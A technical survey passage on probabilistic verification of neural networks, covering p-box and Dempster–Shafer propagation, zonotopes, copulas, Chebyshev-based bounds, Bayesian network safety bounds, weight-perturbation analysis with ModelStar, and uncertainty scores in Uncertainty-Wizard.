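Programs represent p-boxes as Dempster–Shafer interval structures (DSIs), which are lists of intervals with weights that add up to 1. Each weight is the probability assigned to its interval, with no assumption about how that probability is spread within the interval. The probability of an event is therefore at least the total weight of the intervals that lie entirely inside it, and at most the total weight of those that overlap it. To convert a p-box, the program divides the probability scale into equal steps and finds the range of values that each step could cover. With four steps, the top quarter of an input that is uniform between −1 and 1 becomes the interval [0.5, 1] with weight 0.25. If c is uncertain as above, the interval becomes [0.4, 1].

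To add two independent variables, the program adds every interval of one to every interval of the other and multiplies their weights. With four intervals per input, only the pair in which both intervals are [0.5, 1] can give a sum above 1.5. Its weight is 1/16, so the violation probability is at most 0.0625. If the dependence between the inputs is unknown, the program must give that pair the largest weight consistent with each input's own interval weights, which is 0.25, the limit derived above.

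This arithmetic gives loose bounds after the first layer, because neurons that share inputs depend on each other. *Probabilistic verification of neural networks* (Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda) illustrates this with a small network where x₁ is uniform between −2 and 2 and x₂ is uniform between −1 and 1. The output is the sum of two neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). It is at least 2 exactly when x₁ is at least 1, which has probability 0.25. Even with 1,000 intervals per input, DSI arithmetic only bounds this probability between 0.062 and 0.502, because it has to treat the dependence between the two neurons as unknown.

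### Zonotopes, layer by layer

Goubault and colleagues avoid most of this loss with zonotopic Dempster–Shafer structures (DSZ). A zonotope is a star set in which each coefficient simply ranges from −1 to 1. Because every neuron's value is a formula in the same coefficients, the set keeps track of how neurons vary together. The method has five steps:

1. Convert each input's p-box into intervals with weights.
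2. Combine the intervals of all inputs into boxes, and multiply the weights. This step assumes that the inputs are independent.
3. Write each box as a zonotope and apply the weighted sums of the next layer, which is exact.
4. Apply the ReLU. If a neuron's sum is never negative in this zonotope, leave it unchanged, and if it is never positive, replace it with zero. Otherwise enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines and add a coefficient for the position between them.
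5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the output. The weights of the zonotopes that certainly satisfy the condition under test give the lower bound on its probability, and the weights of those that might satisfy it give the upper bound.

In the two-input example, two intervals per input produce the same four quarters as PV's first round, each with weight 0.25. In the box where x₁ lies between −1 and 0 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the inputs are −0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, where each ε ranges from −1 to 1. Their sum s is 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, which can take either sign. The parallel lines are s/2 and s/2 + 0.5, so the output becomes

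0.25 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃.

This is at most 1, so the box is safe. As with PV, only the quarter where both inputs are positive stays undecided, and the bracket is [0, 0.25]. With 100 intervals per input, the bracket narrows to [0.0276, 0.0325].

The shared coefficients matter when a later layer combines neurons. For the earlier network that adds ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), the terms in s cancel in this box, so the zonotope gives the correct range, 0 to 1, while plain intervals give 0 to 2. On the network by Goubault and colleagues, DSZ gives a range from 0.25 to 0.251 with 1,000 intervals per input.

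The number of zonotopes is fixed at the start, and the program can process each one separately. However, this number is the product of the numbers of intervals for each input, so it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Goubault and colleagues compared DSZ with ProbStar on nine ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each of the five inputs followed an independent Gaussian distribution, truncated at three standard deviations from its mean. The tested condition, a violation of the requirement, was that "clear of conflict" receives the highest score of the five advisories. DSZ divided the inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, for a total of 600,000 boxes. The table shows four of the nine networks.

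| Network | DSZ | ProbStar, approximate sets | ProbStar, exact sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0–2.0%, 46 s | 0.0003–5.3%, 207 s | 0.002%, 1,424 s |
| 2-2 | 0.4–8.1%, 48 s | 2.0–9.4%, 299 s | 3.5%, 2,103 s |
| 3-7 | 0.006–13.6%, 44 s | 0.2–7.5%, 331 s | 0.4%, 2,598 s |
| 4-7 | 1.3–10.6%, 44 s | 2.1–10.8%, 419 s | 4.1%, 3,408 s |

DSZ was 3.5 to 10 times as fast as ProbStar with approximate sets, although the ProbStar times were measured on its developers' slightly stronger computer. DSZ gave the narrower bracket on only three of the nine networks, but its bounds are guaranteed, whereas ProbStar estimates the probabilities of its sets numerically. On a tenth network, the condition under test held for every input, and DSZ returned exactly 1 in a quarter of a second. ProbStar gave 0.9801 to 0.9804 with approximate sets and 0.9769, which is outside that range, with exact sets.

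The brackets are too wide to be useful for rare failures. On network 1-6, the upper bound of 2% is about a thousand times the ProbStar estimate. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, DSZ gave an upper bound of 3.4%, while ProbStar estimated less than one in ten million. These tests used exactly specified, independent inputs, so the width comes entirely from the method. They don't show how wide the brackets become with real p-boxes.

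### Sampling from a p-box

Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, attribute the looseness of DSZ to its use of sets. Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative widens a zonotope, and later layers carry the extra width forward. Running the network on a single input doesn't add this width, so they sample from the p-box and run the network on the samples.

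A p-box contains infinitely many distributions, and samples from one of them don't guarantee anything about the others. Chwiałkowski and colleagues therefore build a covering, a finite collection of distributions chosen so that every distribution in the p-box is close to at least one of them. They prove that samples from a dense enough covering represent the output uncertainty accurately, and they give error bounds. In the example with an uncertain c, a covering might include c = 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, along with non-uniform distributions.

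They applied the method to ACAS Xu both as a verifier and as a partial check on how loose the DSZ bounds are. Each sampled distribution yields a probability that could occur, apart from sampling error, while the DSZ bounds enclose all possible probabilities. If the sampled values nearly fill the DSZ range, its width reflects what the analyst does not know about the input distribution. If they fill only a small part, a better algorithm or more intervals could still narrow it.

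### Copulas for dependence

DSZ assumes independent inputs, which is often unrealistic. Goubault and colleagues give the example of networks that take the positions of two trains and the speed of one, and imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System. If one train is always ahead of the other, their positions cannot be independent.

A copula describes dependence separately from the distributions of the individual variables. By a theorem of Abe Sklar, the probability that x₁ ≤ a and x₂ ≤ b equals C(F₁(a), F₂(b)), where F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative functions of the two inputs and C is the copula. Independence is C(u, v) = uv, and inputs that always rise together have C(u, v) = min(u, v). In the two-input example, each input is at most 0.5 with probability 0.75, so the probability that both exceed 0.5 is

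1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + C(0.75, 0.75).

This gives 0.0625 for independent inputs, 0.25 for equal inputs and 0 for opposite inputs. The same sum over the corners of a cell gives the joint weight of any pair of intervals.

Goubault and colleagues first used a fully known copula, which the program updates after each layer to include the dependence the network creates. On their small network, with 1,000 intervals per input, this narrowed the DSI range from 0.062–0.502 to 0.248–0.252. With Gaussian inputs, the range was 0.064–0.093, much wider than DSZ's 0.066–0.067. This is partly because the ReLU turns all negative values into zero, which creates a lump of probability at zero. The copula is not unique below this lump, so the program has to merge the intervals there.

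Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, drop the requirement for a known copula. They use an imprecise copula, which is a pair of functions that bound the true copula from below and above. For example, if C(0.75, 0.75) lies between 0.5625 and 0.6, both inputs exceed 0.5 in at most 10% of cases, and the upper bound on the violation probability falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

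The method also computes a lower and an upper weight for each combination of input intervals, using the copula's two functions. It then tightens these bounds using the fact that all weights add up to 1. For example, if there are three weights, in [0.2, 0.4], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.9], the third can be at most 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. The method passes the tightened weights and a new imprecise copula to the next layer. At the output, it gives bounds guaranteed to hold for every combination of distributions and dependence that the user allowed.

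Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented this method, and they acknowledge that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer and with the number of intervals. With only ten intervals per neuron, the copula of a 50-neuron ACAS Xu layer would have 10⁵⁰ cells. They expect to have to merge intervals further, which would widen the bounds.

### Knowing only a mean and covariance

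Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, require even less: the mean μ of the inputs and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. By Chebyshev's inequality, whatever the distribution, at least a share p of inputs lies in the ellipsoid

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ n/(1 − p),

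where n is the number of inputs. If the network maps the whole ellipsoid into the safe set, the requirement holds with probability at least p.

To check this, Fazlyab and colleagues replace each ReLU, y = max(0, x), with the conditions y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy, and add conditions that link pairs of neurons. They then use a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably at moderate size, to search for a weighted combination of these conditions that proves the outputs stay inside another ellipsoid. If they find none, the network may still be safe, because combining the conditions loses some of the information about each ReLU.

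In the two-input example, independent uniform inputs have mean 0, variance 1/3 and covariance 0, so the ellipsoid is a circle. It stays on the safe side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 only for p up to 0.41. The method can therefore guarantee only that the violation probability is at most 0.59, even with a perfect analysis of the network. If the user also assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, the ellipsoid shrinks and the bound falls to 0.185.

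Much of this looseness arises because a circle limits the inputs in every direction, while only one direction is dangerous. Applying the one-sided Chebyshev inequality directly to x₁ + x₂ gives 0.229, the best possible bound from the mean and covariance alone. The ellipsoids also widen as the number of inputs grows. For five inputs and p = 0.95, the ellipsoid reaches 10 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.3 under the Gaussian assumption.

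### A family of distributions around a known one

*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) starts from a known distribution P and allows part of it to be wrong. Its family of distributions contains every mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, where Q can be any distribution on the same inputs. If P makes the inputs of the two-input example independent and uniform and α is 0.05, the violation probability lies between 0.030, when inputs drawn from Q never break the requirement, and 0.080, when they always do.

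They apply this idea to whole systems, such as a simulated robot with a learned controller, where each starting state leads to a performance score. An imprecise neural network predicts a range for the score. It consists of several ordinary networks (three in the experiments), whose smallest and largest predictions form the ends of the range. The procedure alternates between learning and exploring:

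1. Run the simulator from 200 random starting states and train the networks on the scores.
2. Use Sherlock, a neural network verifier, to find the starting state where the networks disagree most.
3. Run the simulator from 200 more states near that point, and retrain.
4. After 20 rounds, use Sherlock to find the lowest predicted score, and subtract a safety margin.

Here P is a mixture of uniform distributions over the regions explored. Training penalises scores outside the predicted range and, in proportion to a constant β, the width of the range. At the best balance between the two penalties, scores overshoot each end by β/2 on average. By Markov's inequality, the overshoot at each end exceeds λβ with probability at most 1/(2λ). The range widened by λβ at each end therefore contains a new score with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. Dutta and colleagues use λ = 20, which gives 95%.

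The proof assumes that training reaches this optimum for the worst distribution in the family. Ordinary training on 4,200 simulator runs cannot ensure that, and the guarantee includes no failure probability δ to account for an unlucky sample.

The tests covered ten simulated systems with 4 to 47 input dimensions. With 20,000 uniformly drawn starting states per system, more than 99% of the scores were above the predicted lower limit. Dutta and colleagues also compared their ranges with those of conformal prediction, which is valid only for the distribution of its calibration set. To create a mismatch, they calibrated it on the explored regions and tested on uniformly drawn starting states. The new method covered 99% to 100% of scores, while conformal prediction covered 91% to 100% and missed its 95% target on six of the ten systems.

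This is weak evidence of robustness, because the shift hardly affected conformal prediction, which averaged about 95% across the ten systems with and without it. The new method's family of distributions also includes the uniform distribution by construction. Robust conformal prediction, which allows for a shift of a chosen size, reached 95% on all ten systems at its second-smallest setting, with narrower ranges than the new method on seven. On the inverted pendulum, its range was 0.0012 wide and the new method's was 0.042, of which 0.04 was the fixed margin. Dutta and colleagues point out that their method does not need the size of the shift in advance, although the user still has to choose α.

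### How much to assume

The two-input example shows how much each assumption narrows the resulting range. The table gives the narrowest correct ranges, and an actual tool may return wider ones.

| What the analyst knows about the inputs | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Independent and uniform | 0.031 |
| Independent and uniform, except for an arbitrary 5% | 0.030–0.080 |
| Uniform, and both exceed 0.5 in at most 10% of cases | 0–0.10 |
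| Mean and covariance only | 0–0.229 |
| Uniform, dependence unknown | 0–0.25 |
| Range only | 0–1 |

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues warn that replacing missing knowledge with one precise distribution can create a false sense of confidence. The risk is greatest for rare failures. If the requirement were f(x) ≤ 1.99, violations would occur about once in 80,000 cases with independent inputs, but once in 200 under the worst dependence. Wrongly assuming independence could therefore understate the failure probability by up to a factor of 400, compared with 8 for the original limit. Users who assume independence because nobody measured the dependence could thus make the largest relative errors in their strongest safety claims.

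However, a range from 0 to 0.25 is rarely narrow enough to support a decision, and its upper end comes from an unusual dependence where one input falls exactly as the other rises, but only among their largest values. An analyst who can rule that out on physical grounds should do so, and can state the exclusion explicitly with an imprecise copula. Measuring the dependence is better still. If 60 of 1,000 joint recordings show both inputs above 0.5, the violation probability is at most about 7.4% with 95% confidence, without any further assumption about dependence. But an engineer with joint recordings can also run the network on them and count the failures directly, so p-boxes are most useful when the inputs were never recorded together.

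## Verifying networks whose weights are uncertain

The methods described so far take the trained weights as exact and treat only the inputs as uncertain. But the weights depend on the training sample, and the chip that runs the network may store rounded copies of them. Some tools describe this uncertainty with a probability distribution over the weights. Others give each weight a range of possible values without probabilities.

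### Bayesian neural networks and probabilistic safety

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The developer first chooses a prior, a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before training. A common choice makes every weight an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D:

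p(w | D) is proportional to p(D | w) × p(w).

The posterior is a distribution over weights that favours those that fit the data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network, because the network is not linear in its weights. The usual substitute is variational inference, which assumes a simple distribution, typically an independent normal for each weight, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to match the true posterior as closely as possible. Other approximations include random walks through the space of weights, dropout (switching off random neurons) and ensembles of separately trained networks.

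Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define probabilistic safety as

P_safe = the posterior probability of drawing weights w such that f_w(x) meets the requirement for every x in the input set.

Suppose both weights of the two-input example equal the same uncertain number w, so that f(x) = ReLU(w(x₁ + x₂)), and the posterior of w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. At the single point (0.7, 0.7), the requirement f(x) ≤ 1.5 holds if w is at most 1.5/1.4 = 1.071, which has probability 0.76. On the square where both inputs lie between 0.65 and 0.75, the worst point is the corner where they sum to 1.5. The requirement then holds on the whole square only if w is at most 1, so the probabilistic safety is 0.5. On the full square, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, w must be at most 0.75, and the probabilistic safety falls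 to 0.006.

Probabilistic safety puts a distribution on the weights but not on the inputs. A draw of the weights counts as unsafe if any input in the set leads to an unsafe output, so the definition allows for an attacker who sees the drawn weights and then picks the input. NNV's conformal mode instead uses fixed weights and random inputs.

A deployed Bayesian network usually averages the outputs of many draws, and the average can stay within a limit that many of the draws break. In the example, when both inputs lie between 0.65 and 0.74, the average output never exceeds 1.48, yet 45% of individual draws break the limit somewhere in that square. Wicker and colleagues prove that if an output is never negative and exceeds a everywhere in the input set with probability P_safe, its average is at least a × P_safe everywhere in the set. With a = 0.6 and P_safe = 0.9, the average is at least 0.54.

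### Adding up safe boxes of weights

Even for one fixed draw of the weights, deciding whether the network is safe on the whole input set is NP-complete, and a posterior contains infinitely many draws. Wicker and colleagues therefore compute a lower bound on P_safe, by proving whole regions of weights safe at once:

1. Draw a weight vector from the approximate posterior.
2. Put a box around it, with a side for each weight proportional to that weight's spread.
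3. Compute bounds on the output over all inputs in the set and all weights in the box together.
4. If the bounds prove the requirement, keep the box. Otherwise discard it.
5. After a fixed number of draws, merge the boxes that overlap, calculate the posterior probability of each remaining box, and add these up.

Step 3 resembles ordinary bound propagation, except that each weighted sum multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron values. With interval bounds, the product of a weight and a neuron's value lies between the smallest and largest of the four products at the ends of their ranges. The tighter linear bounds also require enclosing each product between planes. In step 5, if the weights are independent, the probability of a box is simple to compute because it is the product of one normal probability per weight.

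In the example with both inputs between 0.65 and 0.75, suppose the first draw is w = 0.9 and the box extends 0.05 each way. The largest output is 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425, so the box is safe, and the weight falls in it with probability 0.242. A draw of 0.8 gives a second safe box with probability 0.061. A draw of 0.97 fails because its box extends to 1.02, where the output could reach 1.53. The probabilities of the two safe boxes add up to 0.30, a correct lower bound on the true value of 0.5.

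An earlier paper, *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019), estimates the probability instead of bounding it. Its method samples weight vectors, analyses each resulting network much as an ordinary verifier would, and counts the safe ones. The user sets the allowed error and the confidence in advance, and after every draw the method uses Massart's bounds, a refinement of the standard sample-size formulas, to decide whether to stop. In the example, an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes at most 738 draws, however many weights the network has. The sampling assumption holds because the tester draws from a distribution that the developer has written down. The box method has no error probability δ, but its bounds loosen steeply as the number of weights grows.

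Wicker and colleagues tested their method on a network with one layer of 512 neurons that advises aircraft to climb or descend. Using 2,000 to 10,500 draws, interval bounds gave a probabilistic safety of at least 0.97 for two requirements and 0.9999 for two others, in 26 to 136 seconds. Linear bounds raised the lowest of these values from 0.970 to 0.987 but took about five times as long. For handwritten digits, they reported useful bounds on networks with more than a million weights. On a network with two layers of 256 neurons, more than half of 100 images had a lower bound above 0.9 when each pixel could change by up to 0.001. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness step.

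### A coding error and tighter bounds

The published figures were too high. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) report in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the method is correct but the accompanying code makes a mistake in the last step. For each weight, the code merges the ranges from all the safe boxes and finds the probability of the merged range. It then multiplies these probabilities across weights, so it counts combinations of weights that no box contains.

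Suppose a network has two weights, and the method has found two safe boxes. One covers the lower half of both weights' distributions, and the other covers the upper half. Each box has probability 1/4, so the correct bound is 0.5. The code would merge the halves into the full range of each weight and return 1. With ten weights split the same way, the correct bound would be about 0.002, but the code would still return 1. Batten and colleagues asked two machine-learning experts to read this part of the code without telling them to expect an error, and both found the same error.

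They also propose better boxes, because a box of fixed size captures very little probability when there are many weights. A box that extends three standard deviations either side of every mean contains 99.7% of each weight's distribution, but for 1,000 weights it contains only about 7% of the joint distribution. The smallest digit network from 2020, with one layer of 128 neurons, has about 102,000 weights, so a box must extend 4.5 standard deviations either side of every mean to contain half the probability. Using many small boxes instead hardly helps, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

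Batten and colleagues therefore start with a small box around each draw and enlarge it step by step until the proof fails. In the example, the box around 0.9 first extends 0.05 each way and then 0.1, and the proof still holds when the box runs from 0.8 to 1. The next step fails, so one draw gives a bound of 0.477. Their second version uses the network's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each weight, to extend the box further in directions that move the output away from the limit. A lower w is safer here, so if the box grows by 0.1 downwards for every 0.05 upwards, it ends up running from 0.7 to 1, and the bound is 0.499.

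They compared the methods using the corrected 2020 code, giving each the same number of bound computations and searching for the best box size for the older method. The table shows the average lower bound on P_safe for six of the nine networks.

| Network | Largest change per pixel | Fixed boxes (2020, corrected) | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
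| Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Colour photographs, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The new bounds are never lower than the old ones, and Batten and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed set of draws. On one photograph, the gradient raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. The last row allows no change to the image, so its bounds cover only the uncertainty in the weights, which is limited to the last three layers of that network.

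A low bound does not show that a network is unsafe. The 0% in the fourth row could mean that almost every draw is unsafe or that the bounds were too loose to prove that any box of useful size is safe. Batten and colleagues compared their bounds with estimates from 50 sampled networks per case and found a gap for most networks. They cite a 2023 extension by Wicker and three co-authors that adds upper bounds, which would help distinguish the two cases. They also cite BNN-DP, a dynamic-programming method that bounds the predictions of a Bayesian network over a set of inputs.

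### How much depends on the posterior

Both methods prove statements about a distribution that the developer supplied. They do not check whether the prior was sensible or whether the approximate posterior is close to the true one, and a poor approximation can make a network look safer than it is.

Suppose the two weights in the example can differ, and the training inputs were nearly always opposite in sign and similar in size. The output then depends mostly on the difference between the weights, so the data constrain their sum only weakly, and the weights are strongly correlated in the true posterior. If each weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and their correlation is 0.9, the requirement holds at (0.7, 0.7) with probability 0.77. Variational inference that treats the weights as independent and minimizes the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence finds the right means but shrinks each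 standard deviation to 0.044, which raises the probability to 0.99. A verifier could then prove a lower bound of 0.98 that is correct for the approximate posterior but wrong for the true one.

A Bayesian network is nearly an ordinary one when its weights have very little spread. Batten and colleagues note that the six digit networks from 2020 have posteriors with standard deviations of about 0.00001, although their own networks start from a prior with standard deviation 1. If w in the example had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.00001, the requirement would almost certainly hold for inputs between 0.65 and 0.74 and almost certainly fail for inputs between 0.65 and 0.76. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the probabilities that it holds are 0.55 and 0.45. The experiments show the same effect, with 89% of correctly classified images having a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1% on the network with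 one layer of 256 neurons.

For this reason, Batten and colleagues trained two more networks with standard deviations of about 0.001, including the one with two layers of 50. These resisted attacks better than the other digit networks, but they also differ in size, so the wider posterior may not be the only cause. A user who doubts any single posterior could use a set of them, just as a p-box represents a set of input distributions. Batten and colleagues mention 2022 work that gives guarantees for such credal Bayesian networks.

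### Ranges for weights: ModelStar

Some weight errors have a known maximum size but no known distribution. Storing each weight in 8 bits to compress a network rounds it to the nearest of 256 levels, so the error is at most half the gap between levels, about 0.2% of the range of the weights. Analogue chips that store weights as physical quantities vary from one device to the next. According to VeriVITAL's documentation for NNV, *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)*, rounding errors can accumulate across layers.

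In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, Meyer (2023) extended two reachability methods to networks whose weights can vary as well as their inputs. The method that is often less precise when only the inputs vary was much more precise than the other when the weights varied too, and it used much less time and memory.

ModelStar, which Tumlin and colleagues built into NNV3, uses star sets for this purpose. Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, write the uncertain weights of a layer as

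W′ = W + ε₁M₁ + ε₂M₂ + … + εₘMₘ,

where each ε has its own range and each M marks which weights that ε changes, and by how much. For a known input x, the layer's output before its ReLUs is Wx + ε₁M₁x + … + εₘMₘx (plus the usual constants), which is already a star set. The centre is the output of the unchanged network, and each uncertain quantity adds one direction. No approximation is necessary up to this point.

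In the two-input example at (0.7, 0.7), with each weight off by at most 0.05, the sum is 1.4 + 0.7ε₁ + 0.7ε₂. It lies between 1.33 and 1.47, so the requirement holds for every such pair of weights. If the inputs or the previous layer's weights are also uncertain, the layer multiplies two unknowns, and ModelStar has to enclose the products in a larger set.

A layer that connects 256 neurons to 256 others has 65,536 weights, and as many directions if each weight varies independently. Zubair and colleagues prove that a box with at most one direction per neuron always encloses this set, and that the box is exact when each ε affects only one neuron. In a fully connected layer, every weight feeds a single neuron, so 256 directions can replace the 65,536 without enlarging the set. In a convolutional layer, the same weight acts at many positions in the image, so the box is usually larger than the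 true set.

Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 1,024 to 256 neurons, changing the weights of one layer at a time. When they allowed changes of 0.2% of the weight range in layer fc_4, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images keep their correct label. Certificated-Robust, a 2020 method based on linear bounds, proved this for 13. Each tool left its remaining images undecided, so neither figure is the share of images that would keep their correct label after 8-bit rounding. Compressed networks also normally have rounded weights in every layer, and ModelStar becomes slower and less precise as more or wider layers vary. It also does not model fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds the results of calculations as well as the weights.

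If the developer already has the rounded network, a simpler way to check a single image is to run that network on it. An ordinary verifier can check a whole set of inputs, with the rounded weights as fixed values. ModelStar is useful when the final weights are unknown, for example before the developer chooses a rounding scheme or when each analogue chip differs slightly. It is less suited to memory faults, because changing the highest of a weight's 8 bits moves the weight by half the full range, about 250 times the rounding error in the test. ModelStar accepts a separate range for each weight, so a user could give one weight a very wide range, but would have to repeat the analysis for every weight that a fault might change.

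A range can also contribute to a Bayesian guarantee, because step 3 of the 2020 method needs a proof that a box of weights is safe. In the example with a single uncertain w, the range from 0.95 to 1.05 is safe at (0.7, 0.7). A normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 gives that range probability 0.38, which is a valid lower bound on the true probability of safety, 0.76. Batten and colleagues say that their growing boxes work with any verification method and that tighter methods would ease the problems with large networks. ModelStar would fit most naturally where only one layer is Bayesian, since its first step is then exact for a single input.

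## Using a network's own uncertainty in testing: Uncertainty-Wizard

Proving that a network is safe for a whole range of weights takes a lot of computation. Testers more often use an uncertainty score that takes less computation and indicates how likely the network's answer to a single input is to be wrong. They use it to choose which inputs to check by hand and, once the network is in use, to decide which of its answers to reject. *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), gives the example of two image classifiers that both label a photograph "dog". One gives this label 95%, and the other gives "dog" 62% and "fox" 29%. A person with time to check only one answer should check the second.

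### Scores from a single run

For each possible label, a classifier computes a number z. A final step called softmax turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

For example, z values of 2, 1 and 0 become p values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network returns the label with the largest p. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, describe three scores computed from the p values alone. Softmax confidence is the largest p (0.67), the prediction confidence score is the gap between the two largest (0.42), and softmax entropy is the entropy of the whole list (1.20 bits). The scores take almost no extra computation, because the network computes the p values anyway.

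According to *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022), most methods that read uncertainty directly from the output target aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 4, and a good classifier should split its probability between the two labels. The Roman numeral IV is clearly a 4, but a network trained only on Arabic digits has never seen one. The network's uncertainty about this numeral is epistemic, and softmax scores often miss it.

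The two-input example shows why. Suppose a classifier gives the label "above 1.5" a z value of f(x) − 1.5 and the label "up to 1.5" a z value of 0. At (1, 1), the softmax confidence in "above 1.5" is 0.62. At (10, 10), far outside the input square, it is more than 0.99999999. Confidence grows with distance from the boundary between the labels, whether or not the training data included inputs in that region.

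### Scores from many runs

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training data. Developers normally turn it off for predictions. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network on the same input many times, so that each run gives a slightly different prediction. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that a network trained with dropout can be treated as an approximate Bayesian network. A deep ensemble collects predictions from several networks trained separately, starting from different random weights.

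With either method, the tester averages the forecasts and takes the label with the highest average. The spread of the forecasts then gives further scores. Suppose five runs give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 that an image shows a stop sign:

- The average is 0.7, so the label is "stop sign".
- The variation ratio is the share of runs that favour a different label, here 0.2.
- The predictive entropy, which covers both kinds of uncertainty, is the entropy of the average forecast, 0.88 bits.
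- The mutual information, which is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, is what remains after subtracting the average entropy of the five forecasts (0.65 bits), here 0.23 bits.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training but multiplies the computation for each prediction by the number of runs. An ensemble of 20 networks needs 20 times the storage and 20 times the computation for both training and prediction. Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 runs or networks gave nearly the same results as 50 or 100.

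Neither method ensures that predictions will disagree on unfamiliar inputs, because all the predictions come from the same training data. If the members of an ensemble for the two-input classifier had weights between 0.95 and 1.05, every member would still be almost certain at (10, 10).

### Calibrated confidence

A network has calibrated confidence if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE), which Sicking and colleagues describe as widely used, measures the mismatch. The tester groups labelled test inputs by confidence and computes

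ECE = the sum over all groups of (share of inputs in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It gives 40 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 30 of those right (75%). It gives the other 60 a confidence of 0.8 and gets 40 of those right (67%). The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.14, so the classifier is overconfident by 14 percentage points on average.

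Temperature scaling corrects the confidences by dividing every z by the same number T before the softmax step. The developer chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out labelled inputs. With two labels, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), and 0.8 (4 to 1) becomes 0.67 (2 to 1). Each group's confidence now matches its accuracy, and the ECE falls to zero.

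Dividing by T never changes the label. With two labels, it also keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, so temperature scaling doesn't help a tester find the wrong answers. A classifier that got 70 of 100 answers right and gave each a confidence of 0.7 would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a tester choose between them. The ECE is an average over the test inputs, so a low value may not hold for a different kind of input.

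### What Uncertainty-Wizard automates

*UNCERTAINTY-WIZARD* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) presents a Python library that computes these scores for networks built with Keras, the programming interface of Google's TensorFlow. Keras developers set whether dropout is active during predictions when they build the network, so predicting both with and without dropout normally requires two copies of it. The simplest way of building a Keras network does not allow dropout during predictions.

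Uncertainty-Wizard replaces each dropout layer with its own version, which it switches on during prediction only when the requested score needs several runs. The developer changes two lines of code, one to create the network with `StochasticSequential` instead of `Sequential`, and one to call `predict_quantified` with the name of a score. This call returns a label and an uncertainty for each input. The function `stochastic_from_keras` converts an already trained network, provided it contains dropout layers.

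For an ensemble, the developer writes a function that builds and trains one network. The library runs it as many times as requested, saves each network to disk and loads it only when needed. It can also train several networks at once, which saves time because one small network leaves much of a graphics card idle. Weiss and Tonella timed the training of 20 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. On a high-end computer with one graphics card, training several at once cut the time from 3 hours 7 minutes to 2 hours 32 minutes, or 19%. On a cheaper computer with two cards, it cut the time from 5 hours 10 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes, or 67%. Part of the 67% saving came from using the second card, which TensorFlow leaves idle by default. On the default card alone, the saving was 43%.

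### Choosing which inputs to label first

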